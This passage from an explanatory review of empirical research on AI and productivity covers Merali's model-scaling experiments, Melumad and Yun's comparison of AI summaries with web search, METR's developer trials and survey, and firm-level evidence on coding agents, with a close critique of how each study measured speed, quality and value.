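| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Carla | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| David | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Eva | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 7.6 |

If everyone pastes the draft, the average rises by a point and the differences between workers disappear. A study would correctly report that AI raised quality and helped the weakest most, even though Eva's report got worse and David gained only time. If all five workers had been two points better by hand, the same draft would have lowered the average from 8 to 7. The average gain from pasting therefore measures how good the draft is compared with what the workers in the sample write by hand, so a firm with stronger writers cannot assume it will see the same gain.

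The last column shows what the average leaves out. Ben and Carla may also have been able to improve the draft, but a study that records only the grade of the pasted draft can't show whether they could. Researchers could check by grading the AI's untouched drafts alongside the participants' work, since matching grades would mean that the participants added nothing.

Pasting in the output also makes the time savings look as large as possible, because people spend hardly any time checking it. Pasting is sensible for a routine email, but in the brand case it would have produced the wrong recommendation whenever GPT-4 did.

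In the Argentine experiment, participants lost access to the AI after the task, and the researchers asked them to explain the root cause of the business problem and recall some details. The researchers also sorted the AI users by how much help they had taken and how much effort they had put in. People who took a lot of help wrote strong replies to the boss even if they made little effort, but they did substantially better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard on the task.

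A manager who graded only the replies would not have noticed the difference, but it would matter when they asked a follow-up question in a meeting. However, the participants chose their own level of effort, so the more diligent ones may have understood the problem better to begin with.

On average, the AI users did no worse on the follow-up questions than people without AI, and those with less education did slightly better (0.17 SD). The questions came immediately after the task, so they measure how well people understood that problem, not whether they would solve the next one better.

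### Learning from a summary or from links

If an AI draft is superficial, a report pasted from it will be too. People who read an AI summary and then write the text themselves can also produce superficial work. Melumad and Yun (2025) tested this in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, which covers seven online and laboratory experiments with a total of 10,462 people. They randomly assigned participants to learn about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either a chat model's summary or ordinary web links. Participants then wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

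People who had read the summaries felt they had learned less and put less effort into their advice. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was less original. Other people, who did not know how the writers had learned about the topic, found it less helpful and were less inclined to follow it.

Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts in one experiment to test whether summaries led to thinner advice simply because they contain less information than a page of links. The difference remained, as it did when both groups used Google and one saw its AI summary instead of the usual results. In another experiment, people still reported shallower knowledge when the chat model supplied web links next to its summary. In *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search*, Melumad attributes the difference to the work of finding and combining sources, which a summary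 does for the reader.

However, the participants had little reason to dig deeper. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and in the first experiments the advice was for an imaginary friend. The result held in later experiments on topics that mattered to the participants personally. But someone who needs the advice for a client might read the summary and then open the links.

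Smaller studies are divided. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites an experiment in which people who researched a topic with ChatGPT found it less demanding than people who used a search engine, but engaged with the material less deeply. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, had 194 people research long-debated topics with a search engine or a chat model and found no significant difference in how much they learned or how critically they reflected on it. With about 97 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.4 SD. People often already hold firm views on debated topics, and the strength of those views seemed to matter more than the tool.

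The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Contractor and Reyes' experiment with undergraduates. On a knowledge test taken right after writing their essays, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without, who averaged 56.3%. Their essays were no more similar to one another than the other students' essays were. About a week later, when the researchers' AI-detection measure no longer showed a difference between the groups' essays, the students who had used AI still wrote better ones (by 0.24 SD).

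Contractor and Reyes let students use AI in addition to books and websites, gave everyone the same time and kept early finishers in the room. Melumad and Yun replaced the links with a summary and let people decide when they knew enough. A summary makes it easy to stop early, and people who are paid the same whatever they write have a reason to. Students who have to stay anyway can use the time AI saves to read more. The difference between the experiments suggests that AI summaries make knowledge shallower mainly when people use them to finish sooner, although the topics and participants also differed. Paying some of Melumad and Yun's participants by the quality of their advice would test this directly.

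## The same tasks with thirteen models: do better models remove the trade-off?

Most of the office experiments tested a single model, often one from 2023, so they don't show whether people with a better model would have both worked faster and produced better output. Merali (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* by giving the same tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The study randomly assigned them to one of 13 models, ranging from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025), or to no AI.

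Most participants came from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for research. They needed at least a year of experience in their field and a salary above $40,000, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening. After a practice run, they did tasks from their own profession, which took about 26 minutes each on average. Professionals with more than five years in the same field graded the work on a scale from 0 to 7.

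Five of the nine tasks needed only analysis and writing, such as choosing a steel supplier for a transit hub or planning how a cosmetics firm should respond to a viral complaint. Merali calls the other four agentic, because they also required people to work with long documents or other software. In one, a manager had to draw up a project schedule in a spreadsheet, and in another, correct a junior analyst's report on Greece by checking it against two International Monetary Fund reports. The models could only exchange text with participants and had little access to tools, so the agentic results are weak evidence about current agents that open files and run programs themselves.

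### Turning speed and quality into one number

A submission earned $15 if it was graded 2 or higher, and another $15 if it was graded 5 or higher. Earnings per minute are pay divided by working time, so they rise when people work faster or when better work earns them the second $15.

| Minutes | Grade | Pay | Earnings per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 4 | $15 | $0.50 |
| 20 | 4 | $15 | $0.75 |
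| 30 | 5 | $30 | $1.00 |
| 45 | 5 | $30 | $0.67 |
| 45 | 7 | $30 | $0.67 |

Reaching a 5 is worth as much as halving the time. A worker who has a 4 after 30 minutes gains by continuing if they can reach a 5 within another 30 minutes. Improving the work from a 5 to a 7 earns nothing, although people who don't know how strict the graders are may aim above 5 to be safe.

### What AI added on average

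With any of the 13 models, base pay per minute rose by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24, and grades rose by 0.6 points (0.34 SD). Earnings per minute including bonuses rose by 146%. About half of that dollar gain came from higher base pay and half from more bonuses.

The percentages depend heavily on the starting figure. The $0.69 is the constant from a regression that adjusts for the task, so it normally describes one reference task rather than the whole group. In Merali's regression without that adjustment, base pay rises 50%, from $0.98 a minute without AI to $1.47 with it. The rise in total earnings per minute shrinks from 146% to 71%. The gain in grades hardly changes, at 0.56 points instead of 0.60.

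Higher pay per minute also didn't mean people saved much time on average. Participants without AI took 26.7 minutes and those with it took 25.0, a difference well within the margin of error. This can happen because a few very fast workers can raise the average pay rate a lot. Suppose two people take 10 and 40 minutes over a $15 task. They earn $1.50 and $0.375 a minute, or $0.94 on average. If AI lets the first finish in 5 minutes but slows the second to 45, the average time is still 25 minutes, but the average pay rate rises 78%, to $1.67.

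So the gain in base pay could have come from a minority who finished very quickly, perhaps by submitting the AI's answer almost unchanged, while others saved little or no time. The evidence is stronger that grades rose without people taking longer.

The gains were also concentrated in tasks that needed only analysis and writing. Total earnings rose by $1.58 a minute on these tasks, compared with $0.34 on the agentic tasks, where the gain was not statistically significant.

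### Whether newer models saved more time

Merali reports that each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. The estimate relates the time people took to their model's release date, counted in months since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People without AI count as month zero. The slope therefore combines the difference between having a model and having none with the difference between older and newer models. It would show a decline even if every model cut task time by the same amount.

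A second analysis covers only the people who had AI and relates their times to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A tenfold increase in compute went with about 6% less time, but the estimate was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). In the plan that Merali registered in May 2025, the main analysis related productivity to training compute, not release date. Merali planned to test 16 models with 200 to 250 people in five professions, including solicitors and software engineers, who are missing from the results.

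Merali attributes 56% of the yearly progress to compute and the rest to better algorithms and training methods, which he calculates by subtracting the compute estimate from the yearly estimate. The split deserves little weight because the compute estimate is uncertain and the yearly estimate includes people without AI.

The same choice of method affects the comparison between speed and quality. The figures below are for the five tasks without tool use.

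| | Per year of release date, with no AI as month zero | Per tenfold training compute, AI users only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task time | About 11% less | About 5% less, not significant |
| Grade | 0.38 points higher | 0.03 points lower, not significant |

People worked faster and produced better work with models released later. When the models are compared by compute instead, neither change is distinguishable from zero. Merali concludes that better models keep saving time while quality stays the same, but this combines the time result by release date with the quality result by compute.

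### The ceiling at 4.3

Merali also had 11 of the models do the five tasks alone and had experts grade the answers with the same guide. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised their grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they used.

The table uses Merali's fitted line for the models and the flat average for people with AI.

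| Calculations used in training | Model alone | People with the model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²³ | 3.5 | 4.3 | +0.8 |
| 10²⁴ | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 4.5 | 4.3 | −0.2 |
| 10²⁶ | 5.0 | 4.3 | −0.7 |

People improved on the weakest models' answers but did worse than the strongest models would have done alone. With a model whose answers averaged 6, a participant could have submitted the first answer within minutes and probably earned $30. People using such a model would have done better by relying on it more.

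### Why people might have done worse than the model

Merali gives two explanations that predict different behaviour. The first, in the introduction, is that users aim for a fixed standard and stop when they reach it. The second, in the results, is that users pull a better draft towards the level of their own work. A third possibility is that they can't recognise better work.

In one task, an analyst had to decide whether an online grocer should switch to a new checkout page. Of 1,000 customers who saw the old page, 12.5% bought something, compared with 14.2% of 1,000 who saw the new one. The 95% confidence intervals run from 10.5% to 14.5% and from 12.0% to 16.4%, so the test doesn't establish that the new page is better. In a good memo, the analyst would point this out and propose a larger test.

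Suppose the AI writes that memo. An analyst who can't recognise why caution is right might prefer a second draft that recommends the new page. Another might make the memo worse by making its cautious conclusion sound more decisive. A third might ask the AI only whether 14.2% beats 12.5%, get an answer that looks good enough and write the rest of the memo from it.

Stopping at a good-enough grade can't by itself explain why people score lower than the model does on its own. Someone who gives a strong model the whole task and submits its first answer gets the model's grade, even if they don't care about improving it. To score lower, they must have changed the model's answer or given it only part of the task, as people do in Castro and colleagues' theoretical model when explaining takes effort. The illustrators, who stopped once their quality curve flattened, kept what the image generator had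 given them.

Some participants may have hardly used the AI. On average, participants rated their use of it at 3.59 out of 5. If a third of the people with a model that scores 6 submitted its answer, and the rest worked alone and scored 3.5, the average would be 4.3 even though nobody had made the AI's work worse. Low use can't explain the results for the weakest models, because a mixture of answers that score about 3.5 can't average 4.3. With those models, people and AI seem to have improved on each other's work.

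The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Merali assigned people to models but not to ways of using them. Participants used the models through a website that recorded their use, so comparing those records with the submissions would show who edited a good answer and who never asked for one. A better test would randomly assign some participants to submit the model's first answer unedited.

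### Whether wrong beliefs about the AI explain it

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on what people believe about the AI. In its mathematical model, a worker with limited time chooses how much effort to put into each project. More effort makes a project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. A worker who judges the AI correctly puts less effort into each project as the AI improves, and completes more good work in total.

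A worker who overrates the AI puts in too little effort, so over some range a larger AI can lower total output. A worker who underrates it works too hard on each project, so output still rises with better AI, but more slowly.

Merali's results are more consistent with people underrating AI than overrating it, because people who trusted the strongest models too much would have submitted the models' answers and received high grades. But Qi and Wang's theory assumes that extra effort improves a project, so it doesn't cover a person whose editing makes a good draft worse.

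*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* partly tests whether people's beliefs about their model matter. It gave 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4, and told some of them that their model was stronger or weaker than it was. Those who believed they had a stronger model submitted acronyms about twice as close to the AI's wording as those who believed they had a weaker one, but these beliefs had no measurable effect on the quality of the work.

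The model's actual strength affected quality. Each step up between three tiers of models raised scores by about 0.44 SD, which contradicts a general ceiling on quality. The effect was clear for outreach messages and acronyms but not for images, which all came from the same image generator. GPT-5 scored the work, and its agreement with human raters was fairly low, about the same as the raters' agreement with one another.

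The rewards also differed. In that experiment, the highest-scoring submission on each task won $10, so people had a reason to keep improving their work. Merali's bonus gave participants no reason to go beyond a 5. This difference can't fully explain the ceiling, though, since the average of 4.3 is below the grade that earned the bonus.

### How firm the flat line is

The flat line is based on 167 pieces of work, or about 13 for each model. Given the spread of grades across the whole experiment, the average for a single model could easily be off by a whole point. The slope also depends a lot on the smallest and largest models, so one unusual group at either end could tilt it. Recalculating the slope with each model left out in turn would show how much this matters.

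Merali's estimated slope for people with AI is −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.155 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to +0.27. This doesn't prove that better models had no effect, because the data are also compatible with a gain of a quarter of a point per tenfold increase, which would add up to a noticeable improvement over several generations of models.

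The results are not compatible with a gain as large as the models' own. The slope for the models alone is 0.51, and the gap between the two slopes is about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The evidence that people passed on little of the models' improvement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they passed on none.

The grades above 6 are less certain. Each model's average comes from about ten answers, and the highest of 11 uncertain averages is probably high partly by chance. The fitted line gives a grade of only 5.0 even for a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations.

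Earnings per minute are even more sensitive to unusual cases, because they divide a fixed payment by time. Judging from the standard errors, they averaged $0.98 among people without AI, with a standard deviation of about $1.70. A few people who finish in two or three minutes can shift such an average a lot. Merali's analyses of time use logarithms, which reduce the influence of very slow workers but not of very fast ones.

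### Translators, whose work did improve

A year earlier, Merali (2024) had run a similar experiment with translators and found no ceiling. Three hundred professionals translated short passages from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They worked first without help, then translated five more passages, in most cases with one of 13 models. Each passage took about ten minutes without AI. Three experienced translators graded each translation from 1 to 7, and an average grade of 6 or higher earned a $2 bonus.

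For each tenfold increase in training compute, translators took 12.3% less time and their grades rose by 0.25 points, or 0.18 SD. Everyone compared had AI, so these figures exclude the gain from going from no AI to AI. Translators in the slower half on the first passage saved about 21% of their time per tenfold increase, and those in the faster half saved about 5%.

AI improved the translations only when the model was strong enough. On Merali's fitted line, translators with a model trained on 10²⁴ calculations scored 4.51, the same as the average for those without AI. Translators with a model trained on ten times as many calculations scored 4.77. Across all models, the average gain in grades was 0.2 points and not statistically significant, because it combined the weak models with the strong ones.

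The contrast with the office tasks may be partly a matter of precision. The translation study had 1,391 graded passages by people with AI, while the flat line for the office tasks is based on 167 pieces of work. The translation slope of 0.25 points is just inside the confidence interval for the office tasks, but it is just outside when measured in standard deviations, because grades varied more in the later experiment.

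The tasks also differ in ways that bear on the explanations for the ceiling. A translator can compare the draft with the original text and see which version is better. The whole job also fits into one request, so there is little left to explain. A consultant writing a strategy for a nervous investment firm has neither advantage.

But Merali didn't publish grades for the models' unedited translations. The translators may have pasted in the AI's version, as most of Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT users did, in which case their grades rose only because the models got better. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With current models, translators might reach a ceiling too, or might do best to leave the AI's version unedited.

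### When people and AI do better together

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) also found that working with a person narrowed the gap between models, but it did not make the stronger one perform worse. The paper analyses data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two models. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39%.

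GPT-4o scored 32 points higher than Llama when the models worked alone, but it raised people's accuracy by only about 8 points more than Llama did (24 points versus 16). People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which is the opposite of what Merali found for the strongest models. Both models are from 2024, so the sizes of these gains are out of date.

People could use their own knowledge to decide between their answer and the AI's, and a right answer stays right however it is worded. People editing a strategy memo can make a good draft worse in many more ways. GPT-4o was also only about 15 points ahead of the average person, while Merali's best models were far ahead of the people in that study. People may add something to an AI that is moderately better than they are and little or nothing to one that is much better.

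Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task. People who were better at inferring what information the AI had performed better with it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. If the same holds for office work, an average of 4.3 could include both people who made good use of the strongest models and people who made their answers worse.

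In January 2026, Merali described plans for ECONbench, a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts who will do standard tasks each time a major model comes out. Merali also plans experiments on AI research and scientific work that takes several days. Grading the unedited AI answer alongside each submission would show whether, over time, people's submissions reflect more of the models' improvement.

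## Software developers: measured time, believed time and value

Merali's participants did tasks a researcher had written, and even a grade of 2 earned them the base pay. Developers of established open-source software have less room for weak work, because other developers review their code before accepting it. METR has run two randomised experiments with such developers working on their own projects, and has asked technical workers how much AI adds to what they produce.

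### The early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, with AI allowed on 136 and not on the other 110. METR paid them $150 an hour.

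When they could use AI, most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues reported the effect as a percentage change in time. This is Lijo's measure of time saved with the sign reversed, so a negative number means faster work.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before tasks were randomly assigned, the developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a job that takes two hours by hand, the measured time with AI would be about 143 minutes and the believed time 96. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction on average and machine learning researchers 38%.

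The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But most of them misjudged whether AI made them faster or slower.

Tasks took 34% longer on average when AI was allowed, but judging by the developers' own forecasts, random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in that group. Correcting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%, and other methods also showed a slowdown. This estimate measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the labelled screen recordings, developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the tasks where they could have. If permission made no difference to those tasks, AI lengthened the others by about 23%.

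### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, though they warn that 16 developers are too few to test each one properly. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The AI struggled with large and complex projects, produced unreliable output, and lacked the unwritten knowledge that regular contributors have.

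The recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. On a job that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 15 minutes, not counting prompting. The AI would have had to save more than that on typing and searching to make the job faster overall.

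The projects' high standards meant that developers could save little time by accepting lower quality. Most of Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT users could hand in a draft almost unchanged, but a reviewer would have sent weak code back to these developers, and the time they then spent on fixes counted towards the total. Faults in the AI's output therefore added to their time. The developers spent about as long on fixes after review in both conditions, and the quality of the submitted code looked similar, which suggests that they had dealt with most of the AI's faults before submitting. On a project with looser standards, they might have accepted the AI's first version and finished sooner.

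Tests of agents working alone support this explanation, because they show that a tool can quickly produce working code that still needs much work from a person before it is accepted. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often build the core of a feature in these projects, but left out documentation, tests or required formatting. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

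Developers may also have done more with AI than the task required. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. If the extra code was useful, the 19% slowdown overstates what they lost. But AI code can be longer without doing more, and developers who said that AI had widened their tasks slowed down less than the others.

Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. That would explain why many kept using Cursor after the study, since a person might reasonably choose a slower method that is less tiring. It would not explain why they believed they had been faster, unless they mistook ease for speed, as Yu and colleagues suggest people do.

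Becker and colleagues expected AI to help more on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. The models they tested are also several generations old, so the 19% slowdown applies to experts using the tools of early 2025.

### The late-2025 trial

In August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) reported the results in February. The last column converts each change in time into work done per hour.

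| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| 10 returning, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| 47 new, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" means that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI. The minus sign is easy to misread as showing that AI slowed them down again.

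Other readers overstate the result. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) describes posts that reported it as an 18% productivity boost and objects that METR made no such claim. The objection is fair because both intervals for late 2025 include zero. The interval for the returning developers runs from a 38% time saving to a 9% loss.

Still, chance alone probably doesn't explain the change since the first trial. If the reported ranges are 95% intervals, the gap between +19% and −18% is a little over twice its standard error. A better comparison would use first-trial results from only the ten developers who returned, since the other six may have differed from them.

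The new developers saved less time than the returning developers, even though their projects included smaller, newer and less mature ones, where Becker and colleagues had expected AI to help more. The difference between the two groups is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance, but it does not support that expectation.

### Problems with withholding AI

METR considers its own estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part in the trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). They did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they had chosen. The trial therefore missed the people who expected the most from AI.

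In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Holding tasks back from an experiment can greatly change the measured time savings. In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI, and two that each take 10 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time from 36 hours to 19.2, a 47% reduction. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the experiment shows a 5% reduction.

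Bowley writes that developers are now so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. That goes further than METR, which says the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some developers may have refused because of the lower pay.

After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly gave up on the longest jobs, the average time without AI is too short, which makes AI look less useful than it was. AI would also look slower if developers did other work while an agent ran but logged the whole wait as time on the task.

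The quality of work done with and without AI was less comparable than in the first trial. Some developers said that having AI changed their code or how many tests and documents they wrote. The time saved understates the benefit if they used AI to write tests they would otherwise have skipped, and overstates it if they accepted weaker code. Determining which happened more would require a separate measure of quality.

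METR concludes that the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, because the people and tasks missing from its data are the ones where AI should help most. After talking to participants, it also thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

METR could change the design by assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, to stop them from holding back particular tasks. But people who dislike working without AI would then have even more reason to refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

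METR has since given everyone the same task. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

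This design avoids the main problems of the late-2025 trial. Nobody had to work without AI, nobody chose which task to submit, and the comparison holds quality constant because it measures how long each group needed to reach the same result. But it compares two models, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than by hand. It was also a pilot with a single task, and an agent can easily test whether a script runs faster, whereas most software jobs have no such clear score.

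### What the survey measured

METR's survey of 349 technical workers didn't take AI away from anyone, so it avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. From February to April 2026, METR asked software engineers, researchers, academics and founders to compare their work with what they could have done without AI. The median estimate was that they worked 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three differently worded questions, and the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

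In one value question, people estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. METR defined value as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR, in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), compares the value gain with two speed gains. The gain on old tasks is how much faster people can do the work they did before AI. The gain on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI, which is what people usually mean when they say how much faster AI makes them.

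### A cheap dashboard

In an invented example, an analyst spends a 40-hour week studying why customers leave, and AI does not speed up that work. A coding agent can now take 5 hours to build a dashboard of the customer data that would have taken 85 hours by hand. The team likes the dashboard but considers it minor, about as useful as 6 more hours of analysis.

| Work this week | Hours with AI | Hours by hand | Value, in hours of analysis |
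| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Dashboard | 5 | 85 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 120 | 41 |

Without AI, the week's work would have taken 120 hours, so the analyst can truthfully report being three times as fast. But the value of the week rose only from 40 to 41, or 2.5%. The old tasks are no faster, since 40 hours of analysis still take 40 hours.

The analyst's choices show only that the value gain lies between these two figures. The dashboard must be worth at least 5 hours of analysis, or it would not be worth building now, and less than 85 hours, or the analyst would have built it by hand. If it were worth 50 hours, the value of the week would have more than doubled, to 85, while the gain in speed would still have been threefold.

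METR shows that under some simplifying assumptions, the value gain always falls between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones. It uses the term "Cadillac task" for work like the minor dashboard, which people do only because AI has made it quick. *Formal Uplift*, a mathematical companion paper by Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), gives an example from their own experience. One of them began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. The apps would once have taken months, but that person had hardly built any before, so they can't have been worth months of work.

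The rule depends on people knowing how much time AI saves on each task and dividing their time accordingly. The developers in the early-2025 trial did not know this, and the same mistake could make the analyst worse off. Suppose the dashboard needs 7 hours of unexpected repairs, so it takes 12 hours instead of 5. That leaves 28 hours for analysis, and the week is worth 28 + 6 = 34, 15% less than before AI. The week's work would have taken 28 + 85 = 113 hours by hand, so the analyst could still report being 2.8 times as fast.

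Similar reasoning applies to estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) put the productivity gain from Claude at about 17%, estimating that people regularly use it for about 11% of work tasks and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR suspects that the result is too high, because the 80% comes from the particular requests that people send to Claude. A translator may save that much time on one paragraph but not on other translation work.

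### Reasons to expect larger gains

Trials that let people work on only one task at a time may miss what they gain from running several agents at once. For METR, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A chat model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and Deng divided that by the time the person had spent typing requests and following up. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1 and 1.5.

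Deng treats these figures as a rough upper limit. They count only the work people gave to Claude Code, which doesn't fill the whole day for most staff. A person who is four times as fast during four hours of coding and no faster in four hours of meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, or 2.5 times as much. Cadillac tasks also inflate the figures. For one staff member, work that would not have happened without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time to do everything by hand.

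Anthropic has reported that its contributors now add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from this report that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than double what a researcher there achieves.

A worked example in METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* helps to show how an eightfold increase in code can become a twofold increase in value. An engineer writes documents and code, and value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. With eight times as many code changes and the same number of documents, value rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If code counted for only a third of the value, the factor would be the cube root of 8, which is 2. This assumes that a line of code does as much as it did before AI, but Becker and colleagues had already warned that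 AI can make code longer without making it do more.

A broader measure is how fast a company's products improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, surveys and interviews to follow 11 weeks of work. Its main estimate, as Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

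This evidence does not depend on anyone's memory of how long a task took. But METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate also concerns a company whose staff build the tools they use, so it is weak evidence about developers who maintain ordinary programs.

### Reasons to doubt what people report

Looking back a year later, the survey respondents put the value gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times. Developers in the early-2025 trial, which was under way that month, believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast. The trial doesn't prove the respondents wrong, because the survey covered other people, many of whom did other kinds of work. Still, their estimate is close to the one that the trial's measurements contradicted, and their estimate of 2 times for March 2026 is also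 self-reported.

Some answers also conflicted. Someone who says last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they would have delivered about half of its value in one month without AI. METR found a meaningful gap between the answers to these two questions. It also believes that people often think about speed even when asked about value, which would push the value figures up.

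METR examined the seven people who had reported a gain of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. Two had published work it could look at, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity. It had too little information about the remaining two.

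METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. They know about the early-2025 result and may have corrected for a tendency to overestimate, which is the explanation METR leans towards. They may also have corrected too much, or do work in which AI helps less.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to complete a long questionnaire. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This is consistent with people finding the tools very useful, but METR considers it weak evidence because nobody had to pay and the answers varied enormously.

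Researchers can also overstate time savings when they estimate them without asking workers. Epoch AI, a research group, used chat models to judge how long engineers would have needed to produce the same code by hand. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

Data from firms also suggest that faster coding does not lead to an equal rise in finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used difference-in-differences to study 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* similarly reports that developers with AI wrote much more code, but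 their releases of new software did not rise as much.

For agents, Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of code changes for revision. A developer can correctly report finishing code much faster while colleagues spend more time checking it.

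## What happens to code quality after a project adopts coding agents

Reviewers stop some faulty AI code before a project accepts it, but people have to read and build on the code they let through when they later change the program. Technical debt is the programmers' term for shortcuts that make those later changes slower or riskier. Timing individual tasks, as METR did, misses most of the extra work this debt causes, because it comes weeks or months later and often falls on other people.

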